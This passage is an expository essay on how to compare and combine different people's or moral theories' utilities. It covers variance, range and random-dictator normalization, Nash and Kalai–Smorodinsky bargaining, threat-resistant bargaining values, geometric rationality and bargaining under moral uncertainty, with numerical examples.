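In 2013 Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalization rewards honesty when voters share beliefs about how likely the outcomes are. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds that this holds when voters do not know one another's utilities. The voting-power argument helps to explain why. If Pia knows nothing about the other reports, her chance of changing the choice between two options is proportional to the gap she reports between them, and her gain from changing it is proportional to her true gap. Her expected gain therefore depends on the product of the two gaps, summed over all pairs of options. For a fixed variance, this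 sum is largest when her reported gaps are proportional to her true ones. Reporting 0 for B would then bring her only 58% of what she could expect to gain by reporting honestly.

Voting methods that use only rankings do worse. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem essentially rules out reasonable ranked methods under which a voter never gains by lying. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023) note in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* that the impossibility persists even if voters don't know the other rankings and believe they are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

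Pia and Rolf know each other's preferences, so Cotton-Barratt's result does not protect them. If each made the reported gap between A and C as large as possible, Pia would report 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and Rolf would report 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. All four options would then tie, including B and D. Jameson Quinn, who specializes in voting theory, has warned strongly against variance normalization. The second-hand account of his warning omits the full argument, but suggests that range normalization may work better in practice because approval voting is a fairly good method.

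### A random dictator

Several of these problems arise because a method averages over options that nobody wants. Max-mean normalization, which Armstrong had favoured, divides each utility function by what a person gains from getting their way instead of a random choice. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (Armstrong, 2019) replaces the random choice with a random dictator. We pick one utility function at random, with probability equal to our credence in it, and follow its best policy. Each function's scale then depends on the gap in its utility between its own best policy and this lottery. Duplicates no longer matter, and the lottery never includes an option that every utility function ranks low.

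If Pia would choose A as dictator, the lottery gives A and C equal chances. Pia's expected utility is 0.5 and Rolf's is 5.5, so their gaps are 0.5 and 4.5. The multiplier on Pia's utilities is therefore exactly 9, and A and C tie. With two equally weighted people, the favourites always tie. A compromise can win when there are at least three people. For example, if everyone gives 1 to their own favourite, 0.5 to the same second choice and 0 to everything else, the second choice has the highest total.

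Pia can break the tie by saying that as dictator she would choose B, which she likes as much as A. This lowers Rolf's expected utility to 5 and raises his gap to 5, so the method shrinks his utilities and A wins by 2.2 to 2.0. A commenter on the post described a similar trick in which people would even give up some of their own utility to weaken others. Armstrong accepts that the method is vulnerable to lying.

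Armstrong also found that the method counts credence twice. Suppose two theories disagree completely, and our credences in them are 0.9 and 0.1. The favoured theory is the dictator nine times out of ten, so its gap is one ninth of the other's and its rescaled utilities are nine times as large. Weighting by credence multiplies this by nine again, so the favoured theory has 81 times the influence of the other. Armstrong considered some obvious fixes, but they make the scale jump suddenly in some cases.

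### New information

All of these scales can change as we learn more about what we could achieve. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gave an example in which we are unsure how large the universe is. Suppose we give equal credence to total utilitarianism and to a rival whose stakes are the same in any universe. Following total utilitarianism instead of the rival gains 1 unit of well-being if the universe is small and a million if it is large, and there is a 1% chance that it is large. The expected gain is about 10,000 units, so we set 10,000 units equal to the rival's stakes. On this scale, if the universe turns out to be small, total utilitarianism has one ten-thousandth of the rival's stakes, and we almost ignore it. If the universe turns out to be large, total utilitarianism has a hundred times the rival's stakes, and we almost ignore the rival.

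Armstrong suggested using a separate scale for each possible universe size, which would give the two views equal stakes in either universe. He noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and left the problem open. In this example, a unit of well-being would count a million times as much in the small universe as in the large one.

The fixed scale is easier to defend than the objection suggests. It leads us to follow the rival if the universe is small and total utilitarianism if it is large. Before we know the size, this plan gives total utilitarianism 99.99% of the expected gain it would get if we always followed it, and gives the rival 99%. Separate scales would produce a tie in either universe, and breaking it with a coin toss would give each view only 50%. The fixed scale is therefore better by both views' standards before we know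 the size. One view loses out once we do, but a good bet can also lose.

This defence leaves open when to fix the scale. Armstrong said in the comments on his *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019) that one should normalize only once, because normalizing at different times gives inconsistent results. A commenter replied that we would then almost certainly regret the scale we had chosen, and that this suggested a problem with the idea.

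Armstrong answered that any method based on future expected values has this feature. Suppose one utility function depends almost entirely on what happens tomorrow, and another on whether someone repeats an action every day for ten years. Two days from now, the first will have almost no spread left, and dividing by that spread will make trivial differences look enormous. One could instead measure the spread at an idealized time in the past, much as a fundamental prior does, but Armstrong thinks this is just another choice of time.

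Learning how much we can affect can change the scale too. The same commenter compared someone who controls one eight-billionth of the universe with someone who controls all of it. On total utilitarianism, the gap between the best and worst policies is eight billion times as large for the second person. On a theory with steeply diminishing returns, it may be only twice or a hundred times as large. Even if both people held the same values, range normalization would therefore make a unit of total well-being count at least 80 million times less for the second person, relative to the other theory. The commenter advised keeping one's options open instead of committing to a scale now, but this doesn't help with decisions that can't wait.

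## Bargaining instead of rescaling

Every rescaling method must set how much Pia's utilities count relative to Rolf's before it can pick an outcome. Bargaining rules pick an outcome without this step. John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. It measures each party's expected gain over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Among the outcomes and gambles that leave nobody worse off than that point, it picks the one with the highest product of gains.

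Suppose Pia and Rolf get D if they can't agree. D gives Pia 0 and Rolf 1, so Pia gains 1 from A and nothing from C, while Rolf gains nothing from A and 9 from C. The product of their gains is zero for both A and C. But if they choose A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p, Pia's expected gain is p and Rolf's is 9(1 − p). The product, 9p(1 − p), is highest when p is one half, so the best choice under Nash's rule is a coin flip between A and C.

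If we multiply Pia's utilities by 100, every product becomes 100 times as large, and the same gamble still has the highest product. Adding a constant to her utilities makes no difference either, because it cancels when we subtract her utility at the disagreement point.

The disagreement point makes a large difference because we measure gains from it. Suppose failed talks lead to a random choice among the four options. Pia then expects 0.5 and Rolf expects 3, so their gains are p − 0.5 and 7 − 9p, and the product is highest when A has a chance of about 64%. This is the midpoint between 50%, the lowest chance of A that Pia would accept, and 78%, the highest that Rolf would accept. Pia does better than before because she likes half of the options, while Rolf really likes only one.

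### The weights a bargain implies

Although Nash's rule doesn't use weights, we can work out which weights would justify its choice. A small change raises the product of two gains if one gain rises by a larger percentage than the other falls. Near the chosen outcome, each party's weight is therefore proportional to one over their gain. The coin flip gives Pia a gain of 0.5 and Rolf a gain of 4.5, so the weights are 2 and 0.22, a ratio of 9 to 1. This is the multiplier on Pia's utilities at which A and C have the same total.

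If gambles are allowed, every Pareto-optimal outcome has weights that make it best in this way. On the line of gambles between A and C, Rolf loses nine points for each point Pia gains, so a gamble in the middle of that line is best only if the weights value one of Pia's points as much as nine of Rolf's. At a corner, where the rate of exchange changes abruptly, several ratios of weights would work.

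Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, Nash's rule doesn't require a group to keep the same weights from one choice to the next. If C gave Rolf 100 instead of 10, the rule would still pick a coin flip, and the implied ratio of weights would rise from 9:1 to 99:1. A group with fixed weights of 9:1 would pick C outright. Rolf might reasonably object that his chance of getting C is no higher even though he cares much more about it.

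### Equal shares of the best attainable gain

Nash proved that only his rule meets four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal and must not depend on anyone's choice of unit or zero. The rule must treat the parties alike if their positions are symmetrical. The fourth condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, with the disagreement point held fixed. Rescaling methods fail this condition, but it isn't obvious that a bargaining rule should meet it. In a negotiation, people can offer to give up an option that favours them in return for a concession, so an option may matter even if nobody chooses it.

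In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that drops this condition. It rescales each party's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and the best that party could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point is 1. It then picks the Pareto-optimal outcome that gives both parties the same share of their best attainable gain. This resembles range normalization, except that the rule equalizes the rescaled gains instead of adding them. Pia can gain at most 1 over D and Rolf at most 9, and a coin flip gives each of them half of their maximum, so the two rules agree here.

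The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules disagree in another case. Suppose two dollars are lying on a path. Pia can reach only the first, but Rolf can reach both. Each cares only about how much money they get, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's rule gives them $1 each, because it maximizes the product of their gains, which rises as Pia's share grows to $1, the most she can get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Pia $0.67 and Rolf $1.33, because it divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, and Rolf could get twice as much as Pia.

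If Pia could also take both dollars, both rules would give each person $1. Removing the outcomes in which she gets more than $1 therefore costs her 33 cents under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, even though neither rule had selected those outcomes. But the disagreement point is artificial, because each person would presumably pick up one dollar if talks failed. With that as the disagreement point, there is nothing left to bargain over, and both rules leave them with $1 each.

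The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies monotonicity instead of independence. Suppose the options change so that one party's best attainable gain stays the same, and the other party can get at least as much as before at every level of the first party's gain. Monotonicity requires that the other party not end up worse off.

Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose Pia and Rolf can have gains of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.75 each, and the rule picks 0.75 each. If we add an option that gives Pia 1 and Rolf 0.7, the most Rolf can get is at least as high as before for every gain Pia might get. But Nash's rule switches to the new option, and Rolf's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would use a gamble to give them about 0.77 each. Neither condition seems compelling enough to settle the choice between the rules.

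### Threats

Bargaining rules can favor an even split when adding utilities does not. Suppose Pia and Rolf have to split a dollar, and lose it if they don't agree. If every cent adds the same utility whoever gets it, all splits have the same sum, so adding utilities gives no reason to prefer 50 cents each to 99 cents and 1 cent. If a cent adds slightly more utility for one of them, maximizing the sum gives that person the whole dollar. Nash's rule gives each of them 50 cents, whatever units we use to measure each person's utility.

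Now suppose Rolf can destroy $20 of Pia's money at no cost to himself if talks fail. If Rolf gets r dollars from the split, his gain is r and Pia's is 21 − r, because her gain now includes keeping her own $20. The product r(21 − r) rises until r reaches 10.5, so Nash's rule gives Rolf the whole dollar. If they could also bargain over Pia's $20, he would get $10.50 under Nash's rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives him about 95 cents of the dollar.

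Rescaling doesn't automatically prevent this. If we include destroying Pia's money as an option and normalize by range, her range is $21 and Rolf's is $1, so he gets the whole dollar again. But a rescaling method lets us leave the threat out of the options, while a bargaining rule must specify what happens if talks fail. A realistic disagreement point favours whoever can do the most damage. We could require one that ignores threats, but people would then have a reason to misrepresent what they would do without an agreement.

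### Money as a common unit

If people can pay each other, they can measure their gains in money. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai used this to define the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Diffractor explains it as a bargain in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. First, each party chooses a fallback strategy, and the two fallbacks determine the disagreement point. The parties then pick whatever produces the most money in total and split the surplus equally through a payment. If the best option gives one party $80 more than the disagreement point and the other $40 more, the first pays the second $20 and both gain $60.

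Payments can also make a coin flip wasteful. Suppose each point of utility is worth $10 to Pia and to Rolf. Compared with D, a coin flip between A and C is worth $5 to Pia and $45 to Rolf. If they choose C and Rolf pays Pia $30, she gains $30 and he gains $60, so both do better than with the coin flip. A payment of $45 would split the surplus equally. As *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out, people can pick a Pareto-optimal outcome first and then pay each other for small shifts, or they can bargain over outcomes and payments together.

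This works only if each party's utility is linear in money, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they already have. For most people, an extra dollar matters less as they get richer. Using money as the common unit also favours the rich, because someone to whom a dollar means little will offer more dollars for the same thing.

The fallback strategies matter when there is no obvious disagreement point. Suppose two people sell hot dogs. One would make $200 alone at the beach or $100 alone at the airport. The other would make half as much in either place, and sharing a location halves what each makes. Together they make the most, $250, if the better seller goes to the beach and the other goes to the airport. Each chooses a fallback that maximizes their own income minus the other's, because this difference determines how they divide the total. Both therefore threaten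 to go to the beach, where they would make $100 and $50. Cooperating adds $100 to their total, and they split this gain equally, so the better seller keeps $150 of the $200 made at the beach and pays the other $50.

But a party can also increase that difference by hurting the other. If one party can, at no cost to itself, do something that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value awards the first party $500. The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a particular list of axioms, and Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that gaining a new option never lowers one's payoff.

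The game of chicken shows why one might reject this axiom. Two drivers head towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. If one car has no steering wheel, the other driver has to swerve. Fitting a steering wheel to that car gives its driver a new option, but it lets the other driver demand that the car with the new wheel sometimes be the one to swerve.

Diffractor suggests using fallbacks that are each party's best response to the other's, so that neither threatens something they would not want to do if talks failed. But most games have many such pairs, and choosing one is another bargaining problem. A commenter also objected that an agent that can commit to a policy in advance may have good reason to commit to a harsh threat.

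Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which aims to make payoffs independent of how much harm each party can do to the other without hurting itself. A threat can still raise a party's payoff if carrying it out would benefit that party, but the increase depends on that benefit and not on the harm.

### Geometric Rationality

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) defends Nash's rule using a veil of ignorance, behind which we choose for a group without knowing which member we are. Maximizing expected utility across the people we might be and favouring the worst-off person both require a common unit. The first also requires the probability of being each person, and the second requires a zero point for each. Garrabrant thinks we have some idea of how to find the probabilities and zero points, but not the scaling factors that would give a common unit.

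Nash's rule needs only the probabilities and the zero points. Garrabrant's *The Geometric Expectation* restates the rule using the geometric expectation, an average found by raising each value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. Behind the veil, we first work out each person's ordinary expected utility, measured from the zero point, and then take the geometric expectation of these numbers over the people we might be. If we are equally likely to be Pia or Rolf and measure from D, a coin flip between A and C scores √(0.5 × 4.5) = 1.5, while A and C each score zero.

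Garrabrant also proves that if some gamble gives everyone a positive gain, there are scaling factors for which adding utilities and favouring the worst-off person lead to the same choice. For Pia and Rolf, we multiply Pia's gains by 2 and divide Rolf's by 4.5. The coin flip then gives each person 1. No gamble has a total above 2, so none can give the worse-off person more than 1.

In general, the proof rescales everyone's gain to 1 at Nash's choice. When all gains equal 1, a small change affects their weighted sum and the logarithm of their weighted product at the same rate, so anything that raised the sum would also raise the product. With three or more people, other outcomes may pass the same test unless we also require everyone to end up with the same utility. Garrabrant added this requirement after the commenter Caspar Oesterheld asked whether the proof showed uniqueness. The result makes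 Nash's rule attractive as a compromise between two ideas of fairness, but it doesn't show that the scaling factors reflect how much anything matters to Pia or Rolf.

Scoring the coin flip above both A and C breaks the expected-utility axioms, because a gamble's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities and can't be higher than all of them. Specifically, it violates the independence axiom. A and C score the same, so mixing each with an 80% chance of C should leave their scores equal. Mixing C with itself just gives C, which scores zero. But an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of A gives Pia an expected gain of 0.2 and Rolf one of 7.2, which scores 1.2.

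This seems to let someone exploit the group. Suppose Pia and Rolf plan to choose A if they do not get C from the 80% chance. Once they have missed out on C, they would prefer a coin flip to A if they chose afresh, so someone could charge them a penny to switch. Garrabrant argues that they should stick to the plan and refuse the offer. Rolf has already had a good chance of getting C, and a fair plan takes this into account even after he has lost.

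One reply is that the group can care about this without giving up the axioms. It can treat A after Rolf has had an 80% chance of C as a different outcome from A chosen without that chance, and give the two outcomes different utilities. Another reply is that Nash's rule is a procedure for settling disagreements, so its choices need not satisfy axioms meant for preferences. The second reply seems right for Pia and Rolf, who can agree that a coin flip is fair without claiming that they form an agent who prefers coin flips. Critics also pointed out that compensation would often be better for both people than a gamble. Garrabrant answered that the argument concerns cases where efficient compensation isn't possible.

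### Bargaining between moral theories

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies Nash's rule to someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. It raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory and multiplies the results. If Pia's and Rolf's utilities belonged to two theories with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and D were the disagreement point, the rule would give A a 90% chance. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence doesn't change the outcome, because the copies' exponents add up to the original one.

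Theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points, including doing nothing, a random dictator, and the worst available result for each theory. If the worst available results are used, an option that nobody would choose can affect the outcome. With equal credences, the worst results among A, B, C and D are 0 for both theories, and A gets a chance of 56%. Deleting B raises Rolf's worst result to 1 and lowers A's chance to 50%. Using each theory's worst result among the Pareto-optimal options avoids this, but a rescaling method can also avoid it by measuring spread only across those options.

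Nash's rule limits fanaticism in simple cases. Suppose Sophie, who has 1% credence in absolutism, can only lie or tell the truth, and the disagreement point for each theory is the worse of the two options. She should then lie with a probability of 99%. But with a different disagreement point, absolutism can still determine what she should do. Suppose disagreement is exactly as bad as lying on the absolutist theory, and more than 396 lives worse than telling the truth on the utilitarian theory. Any agreement is then so much better than disagreement on the utilitarian theory that saving four more lives hardly changes the product, and Sophie should tell the truth for certain.

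The rule's results also depend on whether we consider decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to reducing human extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under these theories, the combinations have the following values.

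| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk, kill one | 10 | −10 |
| Reduce extinction risk, let two die | 9 | 9 |
| Help homeless people, kill one | −9 | −9 |
| Help homeless people, let two die | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, with the worse option for each theory as the disagreement point, she should toss a coin both times, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both decisions together, she should reduce extinction risk and let two people die, which is worth 9 on both. The combined choice is clearly better, but nobody can bargain over every decision they will ever face at once, and this is a serious objection to bargaining as practical advice. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness on a fixed scale gives the same answer whether she takes the decisions separately or together,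 as long as the theories value them independently.

In another of their cases, James has to divide a budget between poverty relief and animal welfare. Each of two theories strongly favours a different cause, and the value of spending on either cause is proportional to the amount spent. If the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory, Nash's rule divides the budget in proportion to his credences in the two theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a bargaining method that supports proportional division, which they say philanthropists already use to distribute billions of dollars.

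Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less impressed by this feature of Nash's rule. The rule ranks splitting the budget and tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it equally, because both have the same expected value on each theory. Most people who want to split their donations would not be equally happy with the coin.

The 2019 draft tentatively concluded, largely because of this case and Jenny's, that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness, and that the best argument for bargaining is its greater resistance to fanaticism. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls it an open question whether bargaining is better than maximizing expected choice-worthiness with a scale based on the theories' structure, as in variance normalization.
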